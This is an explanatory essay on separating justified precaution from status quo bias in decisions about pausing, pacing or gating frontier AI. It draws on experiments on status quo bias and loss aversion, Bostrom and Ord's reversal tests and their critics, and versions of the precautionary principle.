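# How to tell justified precaution from status quo bias in decisions about frontier AI

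## What status quo bias is, and when keeping things as they are is reasonable

Status quo bias is an unwarranted preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. Economists and psychologists have studied it since the 1980s, mostly in choices about investments, jobs and insurance, and people now also use the term in arguments about technology. Supporters of halting or slowing a technology tend to call their proposal prudent, and opponents tend to reply that the supporters are only attached to the world they know. Decision-makers must work out whether the reasons for caution are good or whether the change merely feels like a loss. They now face this question about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

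A decision about a new technology can be a mistaken stop, which blocks or delays a technology that would have done more good than harm, or a mistaken approval, which allows one that does more harm than good. The proposals for AI vary in strength. A pause halts the development of more capable models, for a set time or until some condition holds. Pacing deliberately limits how fast AI capabilities grow, without halting them. A gate requires a model to meet stated conditions before its developer trains it further, uses it internally or releases it. People judge each of these against a baseline, the state of affairs they take as their starting point, and their choice of baseline strongly affects their judgment.

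### Status quo bias and its neighbours

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for keeping things as they are, so not every such preference is a bias. For example, staying in a job because it is the best one on offer is not biased, but staying only because it is the present job may be. Three other tendencies also often lead people to keep things as they are.

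Loss aversion is giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Almost any change brings both, so a person who measures from the present and counts losses double will turn down many changes worth making. The effect depends entirely on the starting point. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the experimenters said a programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% of respondents preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When the experimenters told a second group that 400 people would die under the same programme, 22% preferred it.

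The endowment effect is the tendency of people to value a thing more once they own it. Researchers rewarded one group of students with decorated mugs and another with large chocolate bars, then let everyone swap. About 90% kept what they had, although the rewards had been assigned by chance. Bostrom and Ord do not consider this a clear case of bias, because the students may have grown fond of their mugs, and keeping something you are fond of is not a mistake. They do not accept that excuse from a person judging what would be best for everyone, because that person's own fondness for present arrangements is irrelevant.

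Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. It is easy to mistake for status quo bias because leaving things as they are usually takes no action. The two biases favor different choices when keeping things as they are requires action.

### What the experiments found

The economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser ran the first controlled experiments on the subject, reported in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). They gave 486 students in Boston and at Harvard a questionnaire of hypothetical decisions. One decision had two versions. In the first, the student has inherited a large sum and must choose among shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. In the second, a significant part of the inheritance is already invested in one of these, and moving it costs almost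 nothing. No student saw both versions.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled the answers and fitted a simple rule. If a share *N* of students picks an option when no option is the status quo, about 0.17 + 0.83*N* pick it when it is the status quo, and about 0.83*N* when another option is. In a two-way choice, an option that half the students would pick with no status quo therefore gets roughly 59% when it is the status quo and 41% when the other option is. Being the status quo adds most to the share of options that few students would pick otherwise.

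One of their questions resembles a decision about pacing because it asked for a quantity. Students played a water commissioner dividing scarce water between a town and its farmers. Some read that the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000 acre-feet, others 200,000 or 300,000. These groups gave the town an average of 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000 acre-feet, respectively. Although all the students had the same information about demand, those told the highest previous figure gave the town about 50,000 acre-feet more than those told the lowest.

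These were classroom exercises with no money at stake, so the field evidence carries more weight, though it is harder to interpret. At Harvard, Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared newly hired staff with staff who had enrolled in a health plan before 1980. Among those aged 42 to 51, 22.7% of the new staff chose the long-established Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, compared with 43.1% of those who had enrolled earlier. An earlier study had found that only about 3% of employees switched plans in a year. This looks like inertia, but the Blue Cross plan also let patients choose their physician, so some of the people who stayed may have been keeping a doctor. When a cheaper version of the plan appeared, 466 members did move to it within a year.

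Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991) provide a cleaner comparison in *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, a study of how California households value reliable electricity. One group of customers had much more reliable power than the other, and each group ranked six combinations of reliability and price. According to Bostrom and Ord, 60.2% of the high-reliability group preferred the service they already had, and 5.7% preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the low-reliability group, 58.3% preferred their own service and 5.8% preferred the other group's more reliable, more expensive service. Adaptation may explain part of this, since a household used to outages may own torches and a camping stove, but it seems unlikely to produce a tenfold gap in both directions.

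In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four questions from the original 1988 study with two online samples of 311 and 316 Americans, after registering their plans in advance. They judged the 1988 study underpowered, because on average it had a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size it reported. But three of the four questions, about a road-safety budget, an investment portfolio and a choice of college jobs, showed the bias again. The fourth, about the colour of a new car, showed little or none.

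With car colour, the exception, a buyer has hardly any sensible reason to stick with the old choice, because changing it only takes telling the dealer and the buyer knows what the new colour will look like. The effect was strongest for the safety budget, where Samuelson and Zeckhauser had already noted that a respondent could reasonably suppose somebody had picked the present split for a good reason. Some of the effect in these experiments may therefore be sound inference from limited information. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because the students in the 1988 study also tended to keep their car colours.

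Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-Quo and Omission Biases*, tested whether people favour the present state or favour doing nothing. They wrote scenarios in which change would come unless someone acted to prevent it. Their subjects still preferred inaction, and they reacted more strongly to bad outcomes that followed from an action. In a task that called for no action, the preference for the status quo disappeared. Ritov and Baron concluded that omission bias accounts for at least part of what others had called status quo bias. Baron and Ritov later varied the two factors independently in *Reference points and omission bias*. They again found an overall preference for omission in most experiments, though the gap between acts and omissions shrank or reversed when the outcome was the better one.

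The example closest to technology policy is vaccination. In Ritov and Baron's *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (2012), subjects hesitated to vaccinate a hypothetical child when the vaccine could cause death, even when the disease was much more likely to kill the child. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, dispute the standard reading of such studies and question whether they involve either an omission or a bias. The general finding that people prefer inaction does not depend on this case, but vaccine hesitancy is not settled proof of omission bias.

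### The size of loss aversion

Researchers express loss aversion as a coefficient, the units of gain needed to offset one unit of loss. A coefficient of 1 means no loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman estimated it at 2.25 in 1992. In the largest review, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (2024), Brown, Imai and colleagues gathered 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. At that mean, the average person would refuse an even chance of winning $190 or losing $100.

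Earlier reviews gave lower estimates. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists a coefficient of 1.31 from 17 studies of gambles, and 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, from 33 studies of how consumers choose brands. These differences are large enough to change decisions. If a reform's gains are one and a half times its losses, a person with a coefficient of 1.31 accepts it, while a person with a coefficient of 1.955 rejects it.

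The marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker raise a more basic doubt. Psychologists often explain status quo bias by loss aversion and then cite the bias as evidence for loss aversion. If people mostly prefer doing nothing, as Ritov and Baron found, the bias is no longer evidence for loss aversion. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's results raise a similar doubt, since the bias appeared in questions that mentioned no gains or losses. Across hundreds of estimates, people weigh losses nearly twice as heavily as equal gains on average. This makes loss aversion hard to dismiss, but it does not show that loss aversion is why people resist a particular change. Wanting to avoid a loss is not evidence of overweighting it, so anyone who attributes support for a pause to loss aversion needs other evidence that the supporters are overweighting losses.

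### Good reasons for keeping things as they are

In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), the philosopher Jacob Nebel suggests testing for status quo bias by asking whether a person would still prefer an option after learning that it was not the status quo. If not, that is good evidence that the person prefers it because it is the status quo. Nebel does not take this to show that the preference is mistaken, so he uses "bias" in a neutral sense. Some good reasons for preferring an option exist only because it is already in place.

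The simplest reason to keep things as they are is the cost of switching. The United States might be better off with metric units but still be right to keep its own if converting would cost more than it gained. Nebel isolates this reason with a thought experiment in which a genie can move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost, reversing the signs overnight and giving every driver memories of a lifetime of driving on the right. Anyone who would still refuse is not objecting because of switching costs. We can apply the same test to a technology by supposing that retraining, new rules and disruption to firms would cost nothing, then asking how much of the objection remains.

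Existing arrangements also hold information, since a practice that has worked for years has passed a kind of test, and the people who set it up may have known things that nobody wrote down. Samuelson and Zeckhauser add that analysis takes time and effort, so a person who once chose carefully can sensibly keep to that choice until circumstances change. In *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, Janhonen goes further and proposes that the inclination towards the familiar probably has some adaptive value of its own. That is plausible for settings like those in which the inclination arose, but it gives less guidance about a technology with no precedent, because experience has tested neither the technology nor how well existing arrangements work alongside it.

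Risk aversion can also make it reasonable for someone with a tolerable present to stay where they are when the alternative is uncertain, as Nebel does with his brand of computer. It differs from loss aversion, though the two can lead to the same choice. A risk-averse person dislikes a wide spread of outcomes however the starting point is described, whereas a loss-averse person's choice can depend on that description, as the gap between the two groups in the disease experiment suggests. So if an argument for caution still holds when the baseline is changed, it probably doesn't depend on loss aversion.

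Economists are least likely to accept the reason based on attachment to valuable things that already exist. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), the philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. On this view, a university or a way of life matters as the particular thing it is, not only for the amount of value it holds. Nebel cites the Book of Job, in which God lets Satan destroy Job's family and later gives him ten more children. Few people would think the new children make up for the ones he lost.

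Cohen's bias has limits, which Bader (2013) expresses as a formula in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book in which Cohen's essay appeared. Replacing an existing thing is right only if *y* − *x* is greater than Δ(*x*), where *x* is the worth of the existing thing, *y* is the worth of its replacement, and Δ(*x*) is the extra weight *x* has because it exists. If the existing thing is worth 10 and has an extra weight of 3, its replacement must be worth more than 13.

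Bader also sees a difficulty, because the replacement worth 12 gains extra weight too once it exists, say another 3. Looking back, people have lost 13 and hold 15, so they should be content with a change they were right to oppose. Another doubt is that, as *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) concedes, someone who judges actions only by their results can explain many of Cohen's examples by treating historical significance as valuable in itself. Even so, the examples describe something most people recognise, and it doesn't look like an error of reasoning. But they do require anyone who objects to a change to name the valuable thing at stake. As Nebel observes, a status quo can also preserve injustice and harm, and Cohen's principle doesn't protect those.

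A preference for the status quo therefore does not prove bias. It may be based on switching costs, information, risk or attachment, but an observer can't tell from the preference alone whether it has any such basis. Telling these cases apart requires tests that make people give their reasons. One is the reversal test, in which people who oppose a change in one direction must say whether a change in the other direction would be better and, if not, why the current value is best.

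### Which status quo, in AI?

Nebel remarks that different outcomes can count as the status quo, depending on the criterion. In AI, the status quo could be the capabilities of the models people use today, in which case a stronger model is a change. It could also be the rapid growth in capabilities that developers, investors and customers have planned around. A pause would preserve current capabilities but interrupt their growth, so someone who prefers the familiar could either support or oppose it.

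What feels like a loss also depends on the baseline, even when the facts are the same. Suppose a more capable model would help find a new medicine next year. Someone whose baseline is today's capabilities sees the medicine as a possible gain and an accident with the model as a loss. Someone whose baseline is continued growth at today's pace already expects the medicine, so a pause feels like taking it away from patients.

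People are more likely to continue a project when they have already spent money on it, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser count such sunk costs among the causes of status quo bias. One of their examples is the Teton Dam disaster, whose investigators found that the US Bureau of Reclamation had never stopped building a dam once construction had begun, even when safety flaws were discovered during the work. Another is Lockheed, which kept building its unprofitable L-1011 airliner in the hope of recovering its investment. Its shares rose 18% the day after it announced that it was cancelling the plane. Bostrom and Ord also acknowledge that people who suspect their opponents of a bias against new things can expect to be accused of a bias in favour of them.

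Attachment to existing things can support either side of a dispute about AI. Nebel notes that people sometimes have to depart from the status quo to save something valuable that carrying on as before would destroy. If continued growth in AI would wipe out a craft or a form of schooling that people have reason to cherish, Cohen's principle counts against that growth, however normal it has become.

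Which outcome omission bias favours depends on who is deciding and what the law says. Where no law requires approval, development continues if the government does nothing. In Ritov and Baron's scenarios, change likewise happens unless someone acts, and their subjects tended to let it happen. If a model needs an official's approval before release, doing nothing holds it back, so omission bias and the official's fear of blame both favour refusal.

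## Testing for bias by reversing the proposal

Bostrom and Ord introduced the reversal test, and the blog Philosophical Disquisitions illustrates it with a speed limit. Suppose the government proposes raising the limit from 60 to 70 miles per hour and most people object. If they would also object to lowering it to 50, they must think 60 is about right. They may be able to defend this with accident figures and journey times. If they have no defence at all, there is reason to suspect that they like 60 because it is the limit they know.

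### How the reversal test works

Bostrom and Ord designed the test for a dispute about medically safe treatments that would raise human intelligence. Critics warned of boredom, fiercer competition and more destructive weapons. Nobody can rigorously work out the long-term effects or how good they would be on balance, so both sides rely partly on intuition, and people may not notice a bias in their own intuitions.

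The test starts with a parameter, a quantity that can vary continuously, such as average intelligence. When a critic thinks that raising it would make things worse overall, the tester proposes lowering it by an equally safe method. Most critics would reject this too. They are then claiming that the current value is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse.

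Such a claim may be true, but it needs support. On a graph of how good the results are at each level of intelligence, the curve might have a few peaks, and only those peaks are local optima. Almost every other point lies on a slope, where a small step in one direction is an improvement. Unless something has pushed the present value towards a peak, it would be there only by coincidence. Bostrom and Ord therefore place the burden of proof on people who reject both changes, whereas it usually falls on whoever proposes a change.

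A critic who would welcome the opposite change does not have to explain why the present level is best. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be open to children they have not designed. He also seems to think that parents already have too much influence over their children, so his view may pass the test. The US President's Council on Bioethics, however, expressed doubts about much longer lives in a report on biotechnology, then asked whether the same reasoning meant that people already lived too long. It did not favour shortening the average lifespan or consider the present average ideal, but it said little more about the question. Bostrom and Ord reply that if the council thinks both a shorter and a longer maximum lifespan would be worse, it needs to argue for the present one.

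Sometimes the present value of a parameter is the best one. If everyone became four inches taller, clothes, buildings and vehicles would fit badly, with no obvious benefit in return. Rejecting a change in average height for those reasons doesn't suggest bias.

### Four ways to meet the burden

Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations that a critic might offer. They reject all four for intelligence, but some hold for other parameters.

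One explanation is that evolution has optimized the parameter. The ratio of heart size to body size is probably near its optimum, because people with a worse ratio would have left fewer descendants. This holds only if the parameter has the same role and trade-offs now as in prehistory, and if evolution had enough time to optimize it. A taste for sugar once protected people from starvation and now contributes to diabetes. Bigger brains used to require scarce food and make birth more dangerous, but many people now have plenty to eat and surgeons can perform caesarean sections. Evolution also favours reproduction over happiness, so even a well-adapted trait may be bad for the people who have it.

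A critic can also point to transition costs, which may justify keeping American units of measurement. Greater intelligence might require new school curricula and cause some friction between parents and much cleverer children. Bostrom and Ord answer that society would bear these costs only once, while the benefits would be permanent, and that schools often rewrite their curricula for trivial reasons.

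The argument from risk is the closest to most disputes about technology. Even if the current value isn't the best, changing it might offer small gains and threaten very large losses. Bostrom and Ord accept that this can justify keeping the current value, but only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify keeping it, because unforeseen effects can be good. They imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. Its members could not have foreseen literature, music or humour. Greater intelligence might also help people survive pandemics and other dangers, so an assessment of a change has to include the risks it would reduce.

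The remaining explanation comes from person-affecting ethics, the view that we should benefit people who already exist or will exist whatever we decide. On this view, we have no reason to create cleverer people just because they would live better. Bostrom and Ord reply that present people might benefit from a more capable younger generation, which could invent cures and support them in old age. Almost everyone already alive would also think it foolish to lower their own intelligence by eating lead paint, so they need a reason to think a small increase would not be good for them. A very large increase is harder to judge because it might turn someone into a different person. But growing up also changes children profoundly, and few people think it is bad for them.

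### The double reversal test

Weighing transition costs and risks also takes intuition, so status quo bias can affect the result of the first test. Bostrom and Ord therefore offer a second test, which they explain with a story about poisoned water.

Bostrom and Ord imagine a chemical that enters the water supply, cannot be removed, and will cause mild brain damage in the whole population. Scientists have a safe, affordable gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to offset the damage, and using it seems clearly right. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. If people do nothing, they will become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning, because the damage will heal and the therapy will still work. They could prevent this by pouring more poison into the water, which would be absurd. Bostrom and Ord argue that if it is good to let intelligence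 rise in this case, it would also have been good to use the therapy had there never been any poison, since the result is the same.

The general procedure has two stages:

1. Imagine that a natural event is about to move the parameter, and ask whether people should intervene to keep it at its present value.
2. If so, imagine that the natural event is ending, and ask whether people should undo their intervention. If not, there is a strong initial case for making the intervention even without the natural event.

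This works by separating two meanings of "status quo". It can mean the parameter's current value, which Philosophical Disquisitions calls the average value conception, or the value that results if nobody acts, which it calls the default position conception. The two usually coincide, so a person may not know which they prefer. In the story, people first act to keep intelligence at its current value. Later they leave things alone, even though intelligence will then rise. Anyone who believed the old level was best should have wanted to bring intelligence back down.

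Average height again gives the opposite result. If something were about to make people shorter, they might reasonably take growth hormone to offset it, then stop once the cause had gone. Both choices are consistent with preferring the present height.

### Objections to the tests

Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord need to modify their description of the test and clarify what critics of a proposal must prove. Their own wording supports this. Their definition requires critics to explain why changing the parameter cannot improve matters, yet they accept transition costs as an answer, and someone who cites transition costs may agree that another value would be better. They are also inconsistent about what failing the test shows. The definition says that failure gives only a "reason to suspect" bias,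 but they later write that if critics cannot pass, "the indictment of status quo bias stands". The weaker reading is easier to defend. Critics need a good reason for keeping the current value, and if they have none, others may suspect bias but have not proved it.

Janhonen makes the related point that people who can't state a reason for keeping the status quo aren't necessarily mistaken, because their inclination may still be wise. This is a fair objection to treating a failed test as proof of bias, but it doesn't excuse people from taking the test, since anyone could defend a bad custom the same way.

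Clarke also argues that critics can meet the burden in a way that Bostrom and Ord miss. Their list of four ways does seem too short. For example, it leaves out the attachment to existing valuable things that Cohen describes. Someone who loves an old library can object to both enlarging and shrinking it without believing that its size is ideal. Clarke doubts the Australopithecus example too, because he sees no good reason to think that modern intelligence made lives happier, though it may have made them longer.

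Clarke also claims that the test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord suppose. Bostrom and Ord themselves concede some limits. The test requires the two changes to have opposite effects on whatever matters, but sometimes both changes reduce equality. If rich people became more intelligent, society would become less equal, and if they became less intelligent, it would become more equal. But for people of average welfare, a change in either direction makes society less equal. Someone who cares about equality can therefore reject both changes for the same reason.

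Bostrom and Ord note that the test is less conclusive for large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a local optimum than a narrow one. It would be surprising if the best speed limit lay between 59 and 61 miles per hour, but not if it lay between 20 and 100, so rejecting both 20 and 100 is no sign of bias.

Nordmann (2007) rejects the whole approach in *If and Then*. He thinks Bostrom and Ord attack a straw man by attributing opposition to enhancement to bias, and offer a false choice between believing that present values are optimal and endorsing enhancement. He also objects that they reverse the burden of proof. People who want action on global warming have to produce evidence that the threat is real, whereas Bostrom and Ord expect those who decline to prepare for a speculative future to justify themselves. Nordmann compares this to creationists who want their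 doctrine accepted as just another theory because biologists can't offer absolute proof of evolution.

These charges vary in strength. The choice would be false if critics could pass only by claiming that the status quo is optimal, but Bostrom and Ord also let them cite costs and risks, and Nordmann grants that this criticism doesn't apply straightforwardly to the double test. Clarke replies to the creationism charge that creationists only want equal treatment for their doctrine and don't try to place the burden of proof on biologists. They also have to ignore overwhelming evidence for evolution, and there is no comparable evidence against enhancement. Nordmann's complaint about speculation is weak when applied to frontier AI. In 2007 he could treat intelligent machines within 50 years as incredible, but today's decisions concern models that already exist and successors that companies are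 building.

His strongest objection is that a human being is not a collection of parameters that people can improve one at a time. Janhonen likewise stresses that psychological, social and natural variables depend on one another. Similarly, a driver may want neither more nor less engine power because the car's brakes suit its current engine. A tester who asks only about power will suspect bias, although the driver would accept a stronger engine with better brakes.

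Christian Weidemann argued in a 2009 essay on the ethics of nanotechnology that the double test can also confuse matters, because the practical question is often how to weigh transition costs against benefits. In the poisoning story, society pays for the therapy to avoid brain damage, and it has already paid by the time the water is clean again. Keeping the therapy then shows that the extra intelligence is worth having once the therapy has been paid for, but not that a healthy society should pay for it. Bostrom and Ord assume a safe and affordable treatment, so this difference is small in their example. It could be much larger for a technology that is expensive or dangerous to introduce. Clarke, writing in 2016, knew of no philosopher who had applied the double test in print.

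### Freezing the level of AI capability

Bostrom and Ord wrote about human enhancement, so applying their tests to AI is an illustration, not an established result. One parameter to test could be the level of capability. If someone wants to freeze AI at today's level, the tester asks whether going back to the weaker models of two years ago would be better still. If not, the supporter of the freeze has to explain what is special about today's level.

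The current level of AI capability reflects how much developers have spent and discovered so far, not a process like evolution that tuned it to human needs. A freeze a year ago would have fixed a different level. Transition costs are a better reason against going back to less capable AI, because people and firms have built their work around current models, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of users have downloaded. But these costs are not a reason to stop AI from advancing further.

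Risk can be a reason not to go beyond today's level of AI capability. People have experience of today's models and weaker ones, but not of stronger ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt because researchers can't reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities. It recommends conservative limits that stop development before anyone trains a dangerous system. A person walking in fog near a cliff may stop for the same reason, without thinking that this is the best place to stand.

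Other reasons concern feasibility. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* argues that stopping later would be harder, partly because the economic incentive to continue would be so strong. Secret research would also be harder to catch if one person with a powerful model could do work that used to require a team of PhDs. Reversing the proposal exposes a gap in this argument, because if weaker AI is easier to control, the same reasoning seems to favour a level below today's. Its supporters need to add the plausible but separate claim that withdrawing existing models is harder than not building new ones.

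Person-affecting ethics, which Bostrom and Ord treated as a possible defence of the status quo, can count against a freeze. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Bostrom finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting if only the interests of existing people count. In a discussion of the paper (*Optimal timing for superintelligence*), he says he would not argue that this is the correct stance.

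Many supporters of a pause do not claim that today's level of AI capability is best. *Why They're Worried* (2023) reports interviews with people who signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on large AI models. One of them, Simon Mendelsohn, said that slowing down would give humanity more time to prepare. Someone can support a pause for this reason and still believe that much stronger AI would eventually be better, so a reversal test on capability gives no reason to suspect bias. The useful follow-up questions are what supporters would do with the time and what result would lead them to resume.

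Another signatory struggled to think of any point in history when a six-month cool-down would not have helped people adopt technology better. This reasoning avoids any special attachment to today's level, but it would also justify a new pause as soon as the last one ended. The signatory therefore needs to say when pausing would stop being worthwhile.

### Changing the pace of AI progress

Applied to the pace of AI progress, the reversal test requires people who think today's pace is right to explain why neither speeding up nor slowing down would help. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a survey of Americans, gives a rough idea of how many people hold that view. Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 27% of respondents considered the pace about right, 64% too fast and 8% too slow. The 64%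 and the 8% pass the test because each group would welcome a change in one direction. The 64% could still be wrong, since a person can pass by wanting any change, even a harmful one.

Competition rewards profit, and a pace that is profitable for developers may be too fast or too slow for everyone else. Defenders of today's pace might argue that competition has led to the right pace, but this resembles the argument from evolution and has a similar weakness.

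Defenders of the present pace might also argue that slower progress would be more dangerous. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists several such arguments, including that fast work on capabilities may make progress smoother and that safety work may be most useful just before dangerous systems arrive. The first argument would also support going faster than today. Anyone who uses it to defend the present pace therefore needs a reason not to speed up, such as the time researchers need to study each new model. They also need a reason to think that these considerations balance near today's pace.

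Even the phrase "today's pace" is ambiguous, because progress may speed up without anyone deciding that it should. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of AI restraint, the pace is

φ(*F*) × *x*^ε

where *F* is the current level of capability, φ(*F*) is how productive research is with AI of that level, *x* is the computing power devoted to research, and ε measures how strongly the pace responds to computing power. The model sets ε at 1/2, so four times the computing power doubles the pace at a given level. Research productivity rises tenfold between an AI called the Automated Coder and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. To keep the pace constant over that range, developers would have to cut their research computing to a hundredth of its original amount. At full speed, the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about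 3. If the model is roughly right, people who like today's pace will soon need to support pacing in order to keep it.

Pace may also be more than one parameter. In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom favours moving quickly to artificial general intelligence and then pausing briefly before full deployment, for many settings of his models. Whether he wants AI to go faster or slower therefore depends on the stage.

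A tester can favour one side by choosing which parameter to ask about. Supporters of a complete pause want a lower pace of progress but no change in capability, while supporters of business as usual want higher capability but no change in pace. Each group has to justify the status quo on only one parameter, so a fair tester asks both groups about both. The tester should also ask about small changes, such as making progress 10% faster or slower. Someone who rejects both a complete halt and a doubling of speed has shown no sign of bias, because the best pace could easily lie in between.

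### A double reversal with chips

The double test needs a natural event that would change the pace of AI, which a chip shortage probably would. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) studied the time horizon of AI agents, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete. In their model, the growth of the time horizon must be proportional to the growth of computing power. Using OpenAI's projection of its computing power, they estimated that agents able to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests.

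Suppose an earthquake destroys several chip factories and sets AI progress back by two years. Someone who thought the earlier pace was right must decide whether governments should build emergency factories to restore it. When the original factories reopen, they face a second decision. If governments built the emergency factories, they can keep them running, which would make AI progress faster than before the earthquake, or close them. If governments accepted the slowdown, they can extend it by limiting the use of chips, or let the pace recover.

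| After the earthquake | When the damaged factories reopen | A view that fits both choices |
|---|---|---|
| Build emergency factories | Keep them running | A faster pace would be better even without an earthquake |
| Build emergency factories | Close them | The earlier pace was best |
| Accept the slower pace | Limit chips to keep it slow | A slower pace would be better even without an earthquake |
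| Accept the slower pace | Let the pace recover | Governments should leave the pace alone |

The first row follows Bostrom and Ord's double test, and the third applies the same idea in the other direction. People in either of these rows have a reason to support changing the pace now. People in the second row are consistent but still have to explain why the earlier pace was best. People in the fourth row accept whatever happens when governments do nothing, which may reflect omission bias or a considered distrust of government intervention.

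They may also have a reason related to enforcement. An earthquake that cuts the world's chip supply slows every developer, but a legal limit slows only those who obey it. Someone could therefore welcome the accidental slowdown and still oppose extending it by law, because rivals would ignore the law. The disagreement would then be about enforcement rather than the best pace.

The first row also faces the difficulty Weidemann raises about transition costs. Once governments have paid for the emergency factories, keeping them open may be sensible even if building them without an earthquake would have wasted money. Some people may also regard the expected path of progress as the status quo. Restoring the old pace would still leave AI two years behind that path, so they would want progress to be faster than before until AI caught up.

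None of these choices gives an estimate of how dangerous AI is. Suppose a more capable model has a 90% chance of producing benefits worth 10 units and a 10% chance of causing harm worth 200. Building it loses 11 units on average. If the chance of benefit is 98% and the chance of harm 2%, it gains 5.8. A supporter of a freeze could meet the burden of proof in both cases by arguing that a small chance of great harm outweighs a likely benefit. The argument would be right in the first case and wrong in the second, and only evidence about the probability and size of the harm could show which case applies.

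## Finding out which precautionary principle a proposal relies on

To calculate whether a technology is worth its risks, people need to know how likely it is to cause harm, and often nobody knows. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for such cases, which call for or permit protective action before scientists have established that the harm will occur. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, counts more than twenty definitions. Some only rule out using scientific uncertainty as an excuse to delay protective action, while others would stop almost any new technology, so anyone judging a proposal first has to find out which rule its supporters are using.

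### Three versions

The precautionary principle took shape in West Germany in the 1970s, as part of the country's response to acid rain and pollution of the North Sea. The best-known wording is in the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992. It states that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments must not treat a "lack of full scientific certainty" as grounds for putting off cost-effective measures. Under this weak version of the principle, a government can still decline to act because a measure costs too much, and the declaration doesn't specify who bears the burden of proof.

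The strong version is the Wingspread Statement, which 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists signed at a conference in Wisconsin in 1998. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, "even if some cause-and-effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". The harm need not be serious or irreversible, and the text does not mention cost. It places the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity but does not specify how much proof is enough.

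The prohibition version goes further. Kaivanto quotes a 2002 statement by the environmental campaigner Brent Blackwelder, who would forbid a risky activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Taken literally, this requires 100% certainty, a stricter standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in American criminal trials. The prohibition version dates back to at least 1982, when the United Nations' World Charter for Nature, quoted by the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, declared that activities should not proceed when people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects.

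| Version | Trigger | Required action | Burden of proof | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (Rio, 1992) | A threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Not using uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Not stated | Not stated, but less than full scientific certainty |
| Strong (Wingspread, 1998) | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Precautionary measures of an unspecified kind | On the activity's proponent | Not stated |
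| Prohibition (Blackwelder, 2002) | A risk of significant damage whose nature or likelihood is uncertain | Stopping the activity | On the activity's proponent | Evidence that the damage will not occur |

Who bears the burden of proof and how much they must prove are separate choices. In US drug approval, the developer bears the burden. According to the American Enterprise Institute paper *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), the developer only has to show that the drug meets acceptable safety standards. An approval requirement for AI models could work the same way, so a proposal that puts the burden of proof on developers does not necessarily rely on the prohibition version of the precautionary principle.

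People can easily shift from one version of the principle to another. Someone may argue that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for inaction, and conclude that nobody should train a stronger model until its developer has proved it safe. The premise comes from the Rio Declaration, but the conclusion also needs claims about the size of the threat, what would be lost by waiting and the right standard of proof. Opponents sometimes refute the prohibition version and then treat every precaution as discredited.

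### Whether the rule forbids its own remedy

Sunstein's main objection to the strong version is that it gives no guidance. It requires governments to take precautions against anything that may harm health or the environment, but precautions may do harm too. Keeping a new drug off the market may protect some patients from side effects and leave others to die of the disease. The rule would therefore forbid both approving the drug and blocking it, as well as any compromise, since that would also carry some risk.

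People nevertheless believe that the rule tells them what to do, and Sunstein thinks this is because they notice only some of the risks. He lists five causes. Loss aversion makes people notice losses relative to the present more than benefits they forgo. Many people assume that nature is benign and that danger comes mostly from human intervention. They worry more about hazards that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, than about less memorable ones, such as heat waves. They focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is. And they look at one problem at a time, overlooking how a regulation affects the rest of the system.

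If Sunstein is right, a rule that looks neutral can contain status quo bias. The strong version seems to favour caution only if people already overlook the risks of the present state. However, he doesn't conclude that governments should wait for certainty. He compares sensible precautions to insurance and cites a collection of cases, including asbestos, in which governments responded too slowly.

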